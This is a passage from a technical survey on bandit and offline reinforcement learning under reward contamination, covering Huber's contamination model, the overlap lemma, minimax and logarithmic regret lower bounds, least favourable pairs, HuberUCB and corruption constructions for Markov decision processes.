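| (log T)^1.5 | √(log T) | exp(−constant × √(log T)) |
| (log T)² | log T | a negative power of T |

In the middle row, the probability tends to zero as T grows, but more slowly than any negative power of T, so a loss of order C with that probability still contributes nearly order C to the average. Negative regret in other runs could cancel this contribution, so the theorem bounds the expected positive part of regret, which counts negative values as zero. For some C between T^a and T^b, this expectation is at least of order T^(a−δ) for every δ > 0.

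The theorem cannot extend to s = 1. Auer and Chiang cite an algorithm by Bubeck and Slivkins that has pseudo-regret of order (log T)² on fixed distributions and, with high probability, regret of about √T on reported rewards against any weak adversary, however large C is. An algorithm can therefore avoid the linear loss on reported rewards by exploring more, which need only raise its regret on clean data from log T to (log T)².

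## Bias bounds from robust statistics and how they become regret bounds

An adversary with a fixed budget C can't keep corrupting an arm indefinitely if the learner goes on pulling it. If the adversary can instead replace a fixed share ε of the observations, its budget grows with the length of the run. It can then make two problems look the same for the whole run, but only if the gap is small enough for a share ε of corrupted observations to hide.

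Statisticians studied this limit long before anyone applied it to bandits. In 1964, Peter Huber proposed a model, now called Huber contamination, in which each observation comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary one with probability ε.

### When contamination can make two laws identical

Let P and P′ be two reward laws, and let Q and Q′ be contaminating laws of the adversary's choice. The learner cannot tell P from P′ if

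(1 − ε)P + εQ = (1 − ε)P′ + εQ′.

The overlap lemma states that suitable Q and Q′ exist exactly when

TV(P, P′) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

The condition is necessary because, for any event A, the equation gives (1 − ε)[P(A) − P′(A)] = ε[Q′(A) − Q(A)], and the right-hand side is at most ε.

To see that it is also sufficient, write τ for TV(P, P′) and build the law that the learner will see.

1. For each possible reward, take the larger of its probabilities under P and P′ (or the larger density). These add up to 1 + τ.
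2. Divide by 1 + τ to get a probability law M.
3. If τ ≤ ε/(1 − ε), then 1/(1 + τ) ≥ 1 − ε. M therefore gives every reward at least 1 − ε times its probability under P, and likewise under P′.
4. Let Q = [M − (1 − ε)P]/ε and Q′ = [M − (1 − ε)P′]/ε. Both are non-negative by step 3 and add up to 1, so they are valid contaminating laws, and both mixtures equal M.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) gives Q and Q′ explicitly when τ is exactly ε/(1 − ε). Q then produces only rewards that are more likely under P′ than under P, in proportion to the difference, and Q′ does the reverse.

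Take rewards of 0 and 1, with success probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The total variation distance is 0.1, which equals ε/(1 − ε) for ε = 1/11. The adversary contaminates the first law with rewards of 1 and the second with rewards of 0:

- 10/11 × 0.45 + 1/11 × 1 = 0.5
- 10/11 × 0.55 + 1/11 × 0 = 0.5

The learner sees a fair coin in both cases. Discarding outliers doesn't help, because the fake rewards are ordinary zeros and ones.

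At ε = 1/2 the threshold reaches 1, so contamination can make any two distributions indistinguishable. This is why work on the model assumes ε < 1/2.

### How far apart the means can be

Two laws can be close in total variation and still have quite different means. The largest difference in means between two permitted laws that satisfy the overlap condition is called the modulus of continuity, which Chen, Gao and Ren trace to David Donoho and Richard Liu. Any estimate of the mean must be wrong by at least half the modulus under one of the two laws. Chen, Gao and Ren prove a general result that the estimation error under Huber contamination is at least of the order of the modulus or of the error on clean data, whichever is larger.

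The modulus for means depends on which reward laws the problem allows. We can couple a reward X from P with a reward X′ from P′ so that they differ with probability τ, the smallest value possible. Only the event D that they differ contributes to the difference in means, μ − μ′.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, X and X′ differ by at most 1, so μ − μ′ ≤ τ. The 0.45 and 0.55 coins attain this bound. The modulus is therefore ε/(1 − ε), which is of order ε.

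If the only restriction is a variance of at most σ², let Z = X − μ and Z′ = X′ − μ′. Then

μ − μ′ = (μ − μ′)τ + E[Z; D] − E[Z′; D],

where E[Z; D] counts Z only when D happens. Because Z has mean zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |E[Z; D]| ≤ σ√(τ(1 − τ)), and the same holds for Z′. Rearranging, and setting τ to its largest permitted value, gives

μ − μ′ ≤ 2σ√(τ/(1 − τ)) = 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

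This bound is of order σ√ε and is exact. Suppose P gives a reward of a with probability τ, P′ gives −a with probability τ, and both give 0 otherwise. If a is chosen so that the variance is σ², the difference in means equals the bound. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a is about 10, and the true means are about 0.1 and −0.1. After contamination, the learner sees +10 in 1 per cent of rounds, −10 in another 1 per cent, and 0 in the rest, so it cannot tell whether the positive rewards are real and the negative ones fake, or the reverse.

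Sub-Gaussian rewards fall in between. Their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. It follows that the average of Z over an event of probability τ is at most σ√(2 log(1/τ)). Using this in place of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

μ − μ′ ≤ 2στ√(2 log(1/τ))/(1 − τ),

which is of order σε√(log(1/ε)). The same three-valued construction, with a smaller a, comes within a few per cent of this bound for the values of ε below.

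If the rewards are known to be exactly normal with variance σ², the logarithm disappears. The overlap condition then allows a difference of 2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is about 2.5σε when ε is small.

| Permitted reward laws | Order of the modulus | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | ε | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Normal, σ = 1 | σε | 0.025 | 0.25 |
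| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 1 | σε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| Variance at most σ² = 1 | σ√ε | 0.20 | 0.67 |

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding rate for noise with k controlled moments, σε^(1 − 1/k), which equals σ√ε for k = 2 and approaches σε as k grows. For sub-Gaussian noise, the paper's regression algorithm has an error of order σε√(log(1/ε)). The paper describes this as optimal up to the logarithmic factor, because its lower bound uses normal noise. The calculation above shows that no algorithm can avoid the factor if it knows only that the noise is sub-Gaussian.

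### From bias to linear regret

Let arm 1 have a success probability of 0.5 and arm 2 a success probability of either 0.45 or 0.55. The adversary contaminates only arm 2, with ε = 1/11 as above. The learner sees two fair coins in both instances, so the transcripts have the same distribution however long the run is.

Each pull adds 0.05 to the regret in exactly one of the two instances, so the two regrets add up to 0.05T and at least one is 0.025T or more. With T = 10,000, 0.025T is 250. A learner that picks an arm by tossing a coin has exactly this regret in both instances.

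The same argument works for any class of rewards with modulus ω, if a third permitted law has a mean halfway between the two hidden ones, and it shows that worst-case regret is at least ωT/4. For variance 1 and ε = 0.01, if arm 1 always gives 0 and arm 2 is the arm with rare rewards of +10 or −10, worst-case regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 505. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same ε, the corresponding bound is 25.

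*On Private and Robust Bandits* (2023) studies learners that must also protect the privacy of the rewards. Its minimax lower bound has a separate term for the combined effect of contamination and heavy tails.

Contaminating both arms doubles the bound. Suppose one arm has a success probability of 0.45 and the other 0.55, in either order, so the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.05. With ε = 1/11, contamination can make both look like fair coins, and worst-case regret is at least 0.05T. With K arms, one at 0.55 and the rest at 0.45, regret averaged over the position of the good arm is 0.1T(1 − 1/K), so adding more arms increases the bound little here.

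### Why more data does not help

After n pulls, the average reward of arm 2 is within about 1/(2√n) of 0.5, which differs from its true mean by 0.05. More pulls reduce the random error but not this bias. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimation error is of order 1/√n or ε, whichever is larger, so it stops improving once n is around 1/ε², which is about 120 pulls for ε = 1/11 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

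By the same comparison, contamination matters for regret only if ε exceeds about √(K/T). Noise alone forces worst-case regret of order √(KT), and contamination forces regret of order εT.

Data becomes useful again as soon as the two laws are too far apart for contamination to hide. In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), Chen, Gao and Ren analyse a simple test between two laws P₀ and P₁. It picks the set of outcomes on which they differ most and checks whether the observed frequency of that set is closer to its probability under P₀ or under P₁. If TV(P₀, P₁) exceeds 2ε, the sum of the two error probabilities is at most

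4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2).

With ε = 1/11 and a distance of 0.3, this is about 0.004 for 1,000 observations and 0.000003 for 2,000. If the distance is 0.1, the sum is 1 for every test and any number of observations.

The linear lower bound holds even if the learner knows ε. A learner that doesn't know ε can't tell whether the data are contaminated, since two uncontaminated fair coins would produce the same data. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner cannot construct a valid confidence interval for the true mean unless it knows an upper bound on ε. It also shows that, with normal rewards, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret unless the gap exceeds a minimum size. Above that size, the contaminated distributions overlap only partly, and different lower bounds apply.

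### Turning the share into a budget

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, converting a share ε into a budget of εT usually overstates the corruption. In the two-coin example, the adversary replaces 1/11 of arm 2's rewards with a 1, but 45 per cent of those rewards were already 1 because the true success probability is 0.45. The expected change per pull of arm 2 is therefore 1/11 × 0.55 = 0.05, the difference between the true and apparent means. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected total change is at most 500, while εT is 909.

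A corruption of 500 causes regret of 250, the same C/2 as in the two-arm erasure proof. So for bounded rewards, linear regret under contamination is the usual linear dependence on C, with a budget that grows with T. The result for rewards with bounded variance differs only if we measure corruption by the number of replaced observations. Each fake reward of −10 shifts the total by about 10, so a few replacements can hide a large difference in means.

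The number of contaminated rewards in Huber's model is random, whereas a budget limits that number in every run. *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (2025) makes this distinction and assumes a fixed number. The difference matters little when there are many rounds. If the learner pulls arm 2 throughout, the adversary replaces 909 rewards on average, with a standard deviation of about 29. A cap of 1,000 would stop the adversary early in only about one run in a thousand, which lowers the regret bound of 250 by less than 1.

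### A share of each arm or of the whole run

A share ε of the observations has a clear meaning in an ordinary data set, but in a bandit it could mean a share of the whole run or a share of each arm's rewards. The learner decides how often to pull each arm, so an adversary limited to corrupting a share ε of the whole run may be able to corrupt a much larger share of one arm's rewards.

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) rules this out by requiring that at every step, at most a fraction ε of each arm's rewards so far is contaminated. The adversary may know the past and the future and may report rewards of any size. Even so, the paper's algorithms have regret of order √(KT log T) when ε is small enough.

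This is consistent with the linear lower bound, but "small enough" must depend on the gaps, because for any fixed ε some instances have gaps of order ε that contamination can hide. The per-arm rule forces the adversary to leave roughly the first 1/ε rewards of each arm clean. But detecting a gap of order ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rewards, so these early rewards provide little information about the gap, and regret should still be linear with a somewhat smaller constant.

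If the limit on corruption applies to the whole run and the adversary sees each pull before deciding whether to corrupt it, the adversary can use all its corruptions on the best arm. A learner that pulls K arms equally often gets only T/K rewards from that arm, so the adversary can corrupt up to a fraction Kε of them. Setting C = εT in the coupling proof gives regret of order KεT, as long as Kε is not too large.

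Suppose there are 100 arms with rewards of 0 and 1, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. If each round is contaminated independently, the overlap argument gives regret of about 100. If the adversary can choose which 100 rewards to corrupt, the coupling proof (with the best choice of its constant) gives regret of at least 2,450.

| Limit on the adversary | Largest share of one arm's rewards that it can fake | Regret is at least of order |
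|---|---|---|
| Each reward contaminated independently with probability ε | About ε | εT |
| Share ε of each arm's rewards | ε | εT |
| Share ε of the whole run, chosen after each pull | Up to all of them | KεT |

The last row also covers the attack on learners with low regret. If a learner pulls an apparently bad arm fewer than εT times, the adversary can replace every reward from that arm and hide a gap of any size.

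### Random and chosen positions

Chen, Koehler and colleagues give an example from linear regression in which the choice of positions makes an even larger difference. The learner predicts a response y = wx + noise, where the unknown w is either R or −R. The input x is 1 for a share ε of the data and 0 for the rest. If an adversary can choose which share ε of the responses to corrupt, it can corrupt all those with x = 1, which are the only ones that contain information about w. No algorithm can then have a mean squared error below order εR².

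If the corrupted responses are chosen at random, they include only a share ε of those informative responses, and the rest reveal w. Chen, Koehler and colleagues show that with enough data the error is then of order ε²σ², up to a logarithmic factor, where σ is the noise level, and does not depend on R. For R = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the earlier rate is 1 and this one is 0.0001.

A rarely pulled arm is like the rare input x = 1. If the corrupted rounds are chosen at random, the adversary can't save its corruption for the rounds in which that arm is pulled, even if it sees the learner's action before choosing a fake reward. The rare input in the regression problem is protected in the same way, unless the adversary may also alter x in the corrupted rounds and so turn common inputs into false examples of the rare one. The adversary can't do this in a bandit problem because the learner knows which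 arm it pulled.

The adversary also becomes stronger if it can see the true reward before deciding whether to replace it. For example, it can replace only zeros instead of wasting replacements on rewards that are already 1. By replacing a share ε of rewards on average, it can turn P into any distribution within total variation distance ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that this set of distributions is strictly larger than the set Huber contamination can produce.

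Corruption can now make two distributions P and P′ look identical whenever TV(P, P′) ≤ 2ε. For small ε, this threshold is about twice the Huber threshold. Making a coin with success probability 0.45 or 0.55 look fair now requires corrupting 1/20 of the flips instead of 1/11.

### Identifying the best arm

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) applies these ideas to a learner that only has to name the best arm. Fake rewards can be any size, so even a tiny share of them can move the average reward by any amount. The paper therefore ranks arms by their true medians.

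The motivating example is a survey to find the university department with the highest typical salary. If answers range from zero to a million dollars and a tenth of them are wrong, the average can be off by roughly $100,000. The median of the contaminated answers still lies between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the true salaries. If the chance of a false answer depends on the true salary, that range widens to the 40th to 60th percentiles.

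How much this matters depends on how spread out the rewards are near the median. Suppose an arm's rewards are uniform on an interval of length 2. Altschuler and colleagues show that contamination can hide a shift of up to U = ε/(1 − ε) in either direction, even from a learner with infinitely many samples. They call U the unavoidable bias. The overlap lemma gives the same value, because two such distributions with centres 2U apart have a total variation distance of U.

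With two arms, the adversary can make the better one look worse by U₁ and the other look better by U₂. This shrinks the gap Δ to an effective gap of Δ − U₁ − U₂. If the effective gap is zero or negative, no algorithm can guarantee a success probability above 1/2, however many samples it takes.

The adversary can give both arms the same contaminated median. The learner must then allow for two possibilities. Arm 1 is better if the fake rewards are the lowest ones from arm 1 and the highest ones from arm 2, and arm 2 is better if the reverse is true. This argument needs a class of reward distributions broad enough to include both possibilities, and Altschuler and colleagues assume no particular form for the distributions.

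For uniform rewards and ε = 0.1, the unavoidable bias is 0.11 per arm. Contamination can therefore hide a gap of 0.2, but can only reduce a gap of 0.3 to an effective gap of about 0.08. If the adversary can see the true rewards before choosing which ones to replace, the bias rises to 0.2 per arm, which is enough to hide the gap of 0.3 as well.

When every effective gap is positive, the learner can identify the best arm, but it needs more samples. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of

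Σ log(1/δ)/(effective gap)²

samples on the hardest instances, where the sum runs over the worse arms. In the uniform example with a gap of 0.3, replacing the true gap by the effective one multiplies this figure by about 15. Altschuler and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

The proof by Altschuler and colleagues starts from a clean problem that is known to be hard and treats its reward distributions as contaminated versions of other distributions whose medians are further apart. An algorithm that solves the contaminated problem must then also solve the clean one, so it needs at least as many samples. Coin-flip rewards don't work because the median of a 0-or-1 reward jumps from 0 to 1, and the theorem requires distributions that are smooth near their medians. The proof instead uses an equal mixture of a coin flip and a uniform draw from [0, 1].

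All these impossibility results require contamination that differs between arms. If the contaminating distribution is the same for every arm, the medians may all shift, but a worse arm's median cannot rise above a better arm's. With rewards of 0 and 1, the means also keep their order, and the contamination only multiplies the gap between them by 1 − ε.

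## Logarithmic regret bounds when contaminated reward laws partly overlap

When the gap between two arms is too large for contamination to hide, a learner can still find the better arm, but each pull gives it less evidence. Regret can then grow as slowly as log T, with a larger constant than on clean data. The constant depends on how similar the adversary can make the two reward laws look.

### From the classical bound to the contaminated one

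The classical lower bound, which Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, limits how rarely a consistent learner can pull a worse arm. Let arm a have reward law P_a, and let D_a be the smallest value of KL(P_a, P′) over all permitted laws P′ that would make arm a the best. For large T, the learner must pull arm a at least about

log T / D_a

times on average, because otherwise it would too often miss the case where the arm's true law is P′. For normal rewards with variance 1 and a gap of Δ, D_a is Δ²/2, so the learner needs 2 log T/Δ² pulls.

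Under Huber contamination, the adversary can add a fake component H to P_a in the first instance and another, H′, to P′ in the second. The relevant quantity becomes

D_a(ε) = min KL((1 − ε)P_a + εH, (1 − ε)P′ + εH′),

where the minimum runs over P′, H and H′. Even adding the same fake component to both laws reduces the divergence by a factor of at least 1 − ε, and a better choice can reduce it much further.

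### The proof

Agrawal and colleagues prove that log T/D_a(ε) is a lower bound for any learner that knows ε and is uniformly good. A learner is uniformly good if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whatever the contaminating laws are.

1. In the alternative instance, arm 2 has law P′, with a mean just above that of arm 1. The other arms stay the same. (With a tie, the learner could keep playing arm 1 without regret.)
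2. The adversary contaminates arm 2 with H in the first instance and H′ in the second, and treats the other arms identically in both. Only pulls of arm 2 then affect the likelihood ratio.
3. By the KL decomposition, the divergence between the two transcripts is E[N₂] times the divergence between the two contaminated laws of arm 2.
4. Let E be the event that the learner pulls arm 1 at most T − √T times. In the first instance its probability tends to 0. In the second, the probability that E fails is below T^(α−1) for every α > 0 and large enough T.
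5. The divergence between the transcripts is at least that between two coin flips with these probabilities of E, which is about (1 − α) log T. Since α can be as small as we like, this is effectively log T.
6. Dividing by the divergence per pull gives the bound on E[N₂]. The adversary picks H and H′, and the proof picks P′, to make it as large as possible.

With normal rewards, the theorem needs a small repair. No learner is uniformly good on all normal instances, because contamination can hide small gaps. Uniform goodness must therefore be required only on instances with gaps too large to hide. But this restriction excludes the alternative instance in step 1, where arm 2 is only barely better than arm 1.

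Changing arm 1 as well solves this. In the second instance, let arm 1's true mean be lower by exactly the threshold, and let the adversary contaminate arm 1 in both instances so that its observed law is the same. Arm 2 now leads by slightly more than the threshold, pulls of arm 1 still add nothing to the divergence, and the bound is unchanged.

The adversary can contaminate all the worse arms at once without weakening the bound for any of them. Regret is therefore at least about Σ Δ_a log T/D_a(ε), where the sum is over the worse arms.

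### The least favourable pair

The idea of a pair of contaminated laws that are hardest to tell apart comes from hypothesis testing. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) shows that when the data may come from anywhere in a neighbourhood of either of two laws, the best test is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between one particular law from each neighbourhood. These two laws are called the least favourable pair. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that this test is optimal for any number of observations.

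Let p and p′ be the densities of the two true laws. For two normal laws with equal variance, the least favourable pair is

q = (1 − ε) max{p, c·p′},  q′ = (1 − ε) max{p′, c·p},

where c ≤ 1 is the constant that makes each density integrate to 1. (In general, q and q′ may need different constants.) The adversary adds fake rewards only where the other law is much more likely. As a result, the ratio q/q′ equals p/p′ wherever that lies between c and 1/c, and otherwise stops at the nearer limit. This clipping, according to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), prevents a few contaminated observations from dominating the evidence.

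Agrawal and colleagues prove that the same pair of contaminating laws minimises the KL divergence. They move this pair gradually towards any other pair and show that the divergence is convex along the way and does not fall at the start, so it cannot fall later.

When c reaches 1, both densities become (1 − ε) max{p, p′}, the common law from the overlap lemma. Complete overlap is therefore the limiting case of this construction.

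### What this costs with normal rewards

If ε = 0.1, the worse arm has mean 0, the alternative has mean 1, and both have variance 1, then the constant c is about 0.536.

In the first instance, the adversary places all its fake rewards above 1.12, which raises the share of observations there from 11.8 to 21.8 per cent. In the second, it places them below −0.12, and the share above 1.12 is 40.6 per cent. An observation above 1.12, however large, is therefore 1.87 times as likely in the second instance as in the first. On clean data, an observation of 4 would be 33 times as likely in the second.

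The divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.14, so the learner needs about 7.1 log T pulls of the worse arm instead of 2 log T. The formulas of Agrawal and colleagues give these values for other gaps, again with ε = 0.1.

| Gap | Divergence, clean | Divergence, contaminated | Pulls needed, clean | Pulls needed, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0 | 32 log T | no logarithmic guarantee |
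| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.013 | 8 log T | 76 log T |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 2 log T | 7.1 log T |
| 2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.5 log T | 1.5 log T |
| 4 | 8 | 1.56 | 0.13 log T | 0.64 log T |

Contamination matters most for small gaps, but it also changes what happens with large ones. On clean data, the divergence grows without limit as the gap increases. Under contamination it cannot exceed

(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε),

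which is 1.76 for ε = 0.1. To see why, let the adversary contaminate each law with the other one. An observation then comes from P_a with probability 1 − ε in the first instance and ε in the second, so it is at most as informative as a coin flip with those two probabilities.

The learner therefore needs at least 0.57 log T pulls of the worse arm, however large the gap is. Each of these pulls adds the full gap to the regret, so the regret bound eventually rises with the gap. It is about 2.6 log T for a gap of 4 and 5.7 log T for a gap of 10. On clean data, the bound would fall from 0.5 log T to 0.2 log T between the same two gaps.

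### As the overlap becomes complete

For ε = 0.1, contamination completely hides any gap up to a threshold of about 0.279. If the gap exceeds this threshold by a small amount x, the divergence is about 0.25x², so the learner needs about 4 log T/x² pulls. This number tends to infinity as x tends to 0. At the threshold, the divergence is zero, no number of pulls is enough, and worst-case regret is linear.

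In runs of realistic length, the change is less abrupt than in the asymptotic bound. With a gap of 0.3, the bound is about 9,300 log T pulls, which exceeds T until T is around 108,000. Even if the learner pulled the arm in every round of a 10,000-round run, it would accumulate a divergence of only about 1.1, and by Pinsker's inequality the two error probabilities would still add up to at least 0.26. So a gap slightly above the threshold gives a logarithmic rate asymptotically, but over 10,000 rounds the problem is hardly easier than with a gap below it.

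The divergence also vanishes as ε approaches 1/2, whatever the gap. By the bound for large gaps, the learner needs at least 12 log T pulls when ε = 0.4 and about 1,250 log T when ε = 0.49. A learner that doesn't know an upper bound on ε smaller than 1/2 has to allow for values arbitrarily close to 1/2, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it cannot guarantee logarithmic regret. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* points out that Huber's test also requires a known ε, because its clipping limits depend on ε.

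### The corrupted gap for two-valued rewards

Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) had earlier derived simpler bounds of the same kind in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*. Their motivating example is a beekeeper who chooses a treatment against mites each year and counts the dead mites by hand. If the counts followed a Poisson law with mean 100, their standard deviation would be 10, but in published data it is above 200. Some of this variation may be real and some may be counting error, but the errors do not depend on the beekeeper's earlier treatments.

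The lower bound uses two coins with success probabilities (1 − Δ)/2 and (1 + Δ)/2. The adversary contaminates the worse coin with ones and the better coin with zeros. The difference between their observed success probabilities is then

g = (1 − ε)Δ − ε,

and the divergence is g log((1 + g)/(1 − g)). With success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the learner sees coins with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63. The divergence falls from 0.34 to 0.14, so the learner needs 7.2 log T pulls of the worse arm instead of 3.0 log T.

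Basu and colleagues express this in terms of the standard deviation σ, so that it also applies to rewards on other scales. Their corrupted gap is

(1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ,

and they replace g by the corrupted gap divided by 2σ. For a nearly fair coin, 2σ is close to 1 and the two versions agree. Otherwise theirs overstates the divergence, which gives a valid but weaker bound. In the example, it is 5.7 log T instead of 7.2 log T.

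The ratio of the gap to σ determines which of three bounds applies.

| Gap | For ε = 0.1 | Lower bound on pulls of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2εσ/√(1 − 2ε) | Up to 0.22σ | No logarithmic guarantee is possible |
| Between that value and 2σ | 0.22σ to 2σ | Depends on the corrupted gap and σ |
| Above 2σ | Above 2σ | log T/[(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)], or 0.57 log T |

Heavy tails can make large gaps less useful even without contamination. Basu and colleagues show this for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where the divergence grows only logarithmically with the gap.

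### How close HuberUCB comes

Basu and colleagues also propose HuberUCB, an algorithm that replaces the average reward in UCB with Huber's estimator. This estimator limits the influence of any observation further than β from the estimate. Its confidence bonus includes a term proportional to βε that does not vanish with more data, because contamination can bias the estimate by that much.

For rewards that are symmetric around their mean, Basu and colleagues set β = 4σ. The effective gap in the upper bound is then

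(p − ε)Δ − 32εσ,

where p is the probability that a true reward falls within 2σ of its mean. The upper bound has the same general form as the lower bound. For moderate gaps, the number of pulls is of order σ² log T divided by the square of the effective gap, and for very large gaps it is a constant times log T.

The constants are far apart, though. With normal rewards and ε = 0.05, contamination can completely hide a gap of up to 0.13σ, while HuberUCB's guarantee covers only gaps above about 1.8σ. Between these values, the two results leave open whether logarithmic regret is possible, although the divergence of Agrawal and colleagues is positive throughout that range. For very large gaps, the lower bound is 0.38 log T pulls and the upper bound is about 63 log T. Part of this difference comes from forced exploration, which HuberUCB needs because its estimator is unreliable with few observations.

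Without symmetry, the corrupted gap from the coin example is too optimistic. For ε = 0.01, corruption can hide a gap of 0.02σ in the coin construction, but it can hide a gap of 0.20σ by disguising rare, large rewards.

HuberUCB can handle asymmetric rewards if its bonus also covers the estimator's own bias, which is at most 2σ²/β. A larger β reduces this bias but increases the effect of contamination. Setting β = σ/√(2ε) balances the two, and for ε = 0.01 the guarantee holds for gaps above about 1.2σ. This is six times the largest gap that contamination can hide, but both thresholds are proportional to σ√ε when ε is small.

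### Independent contamination and adaptive adversaries

In both papers, an independent coin flip decides whether each observation is fake. Basu and colleagues also keep each arm's contaminating law fixed and independent of the learner's past actions. Agrawal and colleagues let it change over time, but their lower bound needs only fixed laws. The lower bound also applies to any adversary that can carry out the same attack, though a more capable one may force higher regret, depending on what it can adapt.

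- **The fake rewards.** Suppose the adversary can choose each contaminating law based on the history, but an independent coin flip still decides which observations are fake. Every pull of arm a then contributes a divergence of at least D_a(ε), so adapting the laws cannot improve this lower-bound argument. A similar result holds in testing. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) shows that a suitably normalised version of Huber's test keeps its limit on false alarms when each observation's law depends on earlier ones, provided it stays within the allowed neighbourhood.
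- **Which true rewards to replace.** With ε = 0.1, an adversary that sees each true reward first can make coins with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 look like 0.4 and 0.6, instead of 0.37 and 0.63. The divergence falls to 0.081 and the learner needs 12.3 log T pulls of the worse arm. Huber's 1965 construction also gives a least favourable pair for this kind of contamination.
- **Which pulls to corrupt.** An adversary that may corrupt a share ε of the whole run, and sees each pull first, can fake every reward from a rarely pulled arm, so no learner can guarantee logarithmic regret against it.

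## Constructions for Markov decision processes

A bandit learner can pull any arm in any round, but a learner in a Markov decision process has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and the action affects what it can earn afterwards. Both features can help an adversary. Some actions appear so rarely in the data that faking their rewards takes little corruption, and a learner with one false belief may end up in a bad state and lose reward at every remaining step.

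Each episode has H steps unless noted otherwise. A policy's value is its expected total reward per episode, and its loss is the best policy's value minus its own.

### A tree with one hidden reward

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that must choose a policy from existing data without taking any actions itself, as in medicine or driving, where experiments can endanger people. Each of the N data entries records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With S states and A actions there are SA state–action pairs, and a fixed distribution determines how often each pair appears. The adversary sees all the data and may replace a share ε of the entries.

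The process is a tree, and the learner starts at the root. At each inner node, half of the actions lead to child nodes and the other half keep the learner at the same node. At a leaf, every action keeps the learner there. Transitions are deterministic, so the two instances differ only in their rewards.

- In the clean instance, one action a* at one leaf s* gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε/2. Every other reward is 0, and there is no corruption.
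- In the attacked instance, a second pair (s′, a′) gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε. The adversary changes each of these ones to 0.

The proof then counts how many rewards the adversary has to erase.

1. Let (s′, a′) be the pair that appears least often in the data. It makes up at most 1/(SA) of the entries.
2. The average number of ones from this pair is therefore at most N × 1/(SA) × SAε = εN, which is the adversary's whole budget.
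3. If the actual number is no higher than εN, the adversary erases all of them. The data then look exactly as they would in the clean instance, so the learner returns the same policy.
4. Suppose L steps remain once the learner reaches a leaf, and write g for SAε/2. If the policy takes a* at s* in y steps on average, it loses g(L − y) in the clean instance. In the attacked instance it loses at least gy, because (s′, a′) would have paid g more in each of those steps.
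5. The two losses add up to at least gL, so one of them is at least L·SAε/4.

The tree is shallow enough for L to be at least about H/2, so the loss is of order HSAε.

For example, a tree with a root, two children and four leaves, and four actions at each node, has SA = 28. Let H = 20 and ε = 0.01, and suppose that all 28 pairs are equally common among 10,000 entries. The pair (s′, a′) then appears about 357 times, with about 100 ones, and the adversary may change 100 entries. Reaching a leaf takes two steps, so 18 remain. The best policy earns 2.52 in the clean instance and 5.04 in the attacked one, and any single policy falls short of the best by at least 1.26 in one of the two instances.

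### How often the budget is enough

Zhang and colleagues show that the two data sets match with probability at least 1/4. The pair appears no more often than expected with probability at least 1/2. Given that, the number of ones stays within budget with probability at least 1/2.

Counting the ones directly gives a better figure. Each entry is a 1 from (s′, a′) with probability at most ε, so there are at most εN such ones about half the time or more. Lowering both reward probabilities in the example by a fifth improves this further, because the adversary then has to erase about 80 ones on average, and 100 changes are enough about 99 per cent of the time. The expected loss in one of the two instances is still about 1.0.

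The proof also needs a′ to lead back to s′, a condition that the published version leaves out. If a′ led to a child node, the learner could collect its reward only once per episode, and the bound would lose its factor of H. At least half of all pairs lead back to the same state, and choosing the rarest of these makes the bound smaller by a factor of at most two.

The factor SA arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes on one state-action pair. In the example, the adversary replaces only 1 per cent of the data but 28 per cent of the entries for (s′, a′). Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the robust estimation of a single mean, where the error need not grow with the dimension. Here the learner must estimate SA separate means, and the adversary can attack whichever has the least data. Once SA reaches 1/ε, the adversary can fake every reward from one pair.

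The learner could not avoid the lower bound by choosing the sampling distribution, because the instances can depend on that distribution, and even a uniform one gives each state-action pair only 1/(SA) of the data.

### When the data hardly cover an action

If one action is much rarer than the rest, the adversary can do more damage to a learner that doesn't know whether the data are corrupt. Zhang and colleagues show this with two arms and no states. Arm 1 makes up a share p ≥ ε of the data, and arm 2 has a mean reward of 1/2.

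Arm 1 has a mean of 1/2 + ε/(2p) in a clean instance and 1/2 − ε/(2p) in an attacked one. To make the attacked data look clean, the adversary has to change a share ε/p of arm 1's rewards from 0 to 1, which is a share ε of all the data. A learner whose loss on clean data tends to zero must choose arm 1 on this data, so it loses ε/(2p) in the attacked instance.

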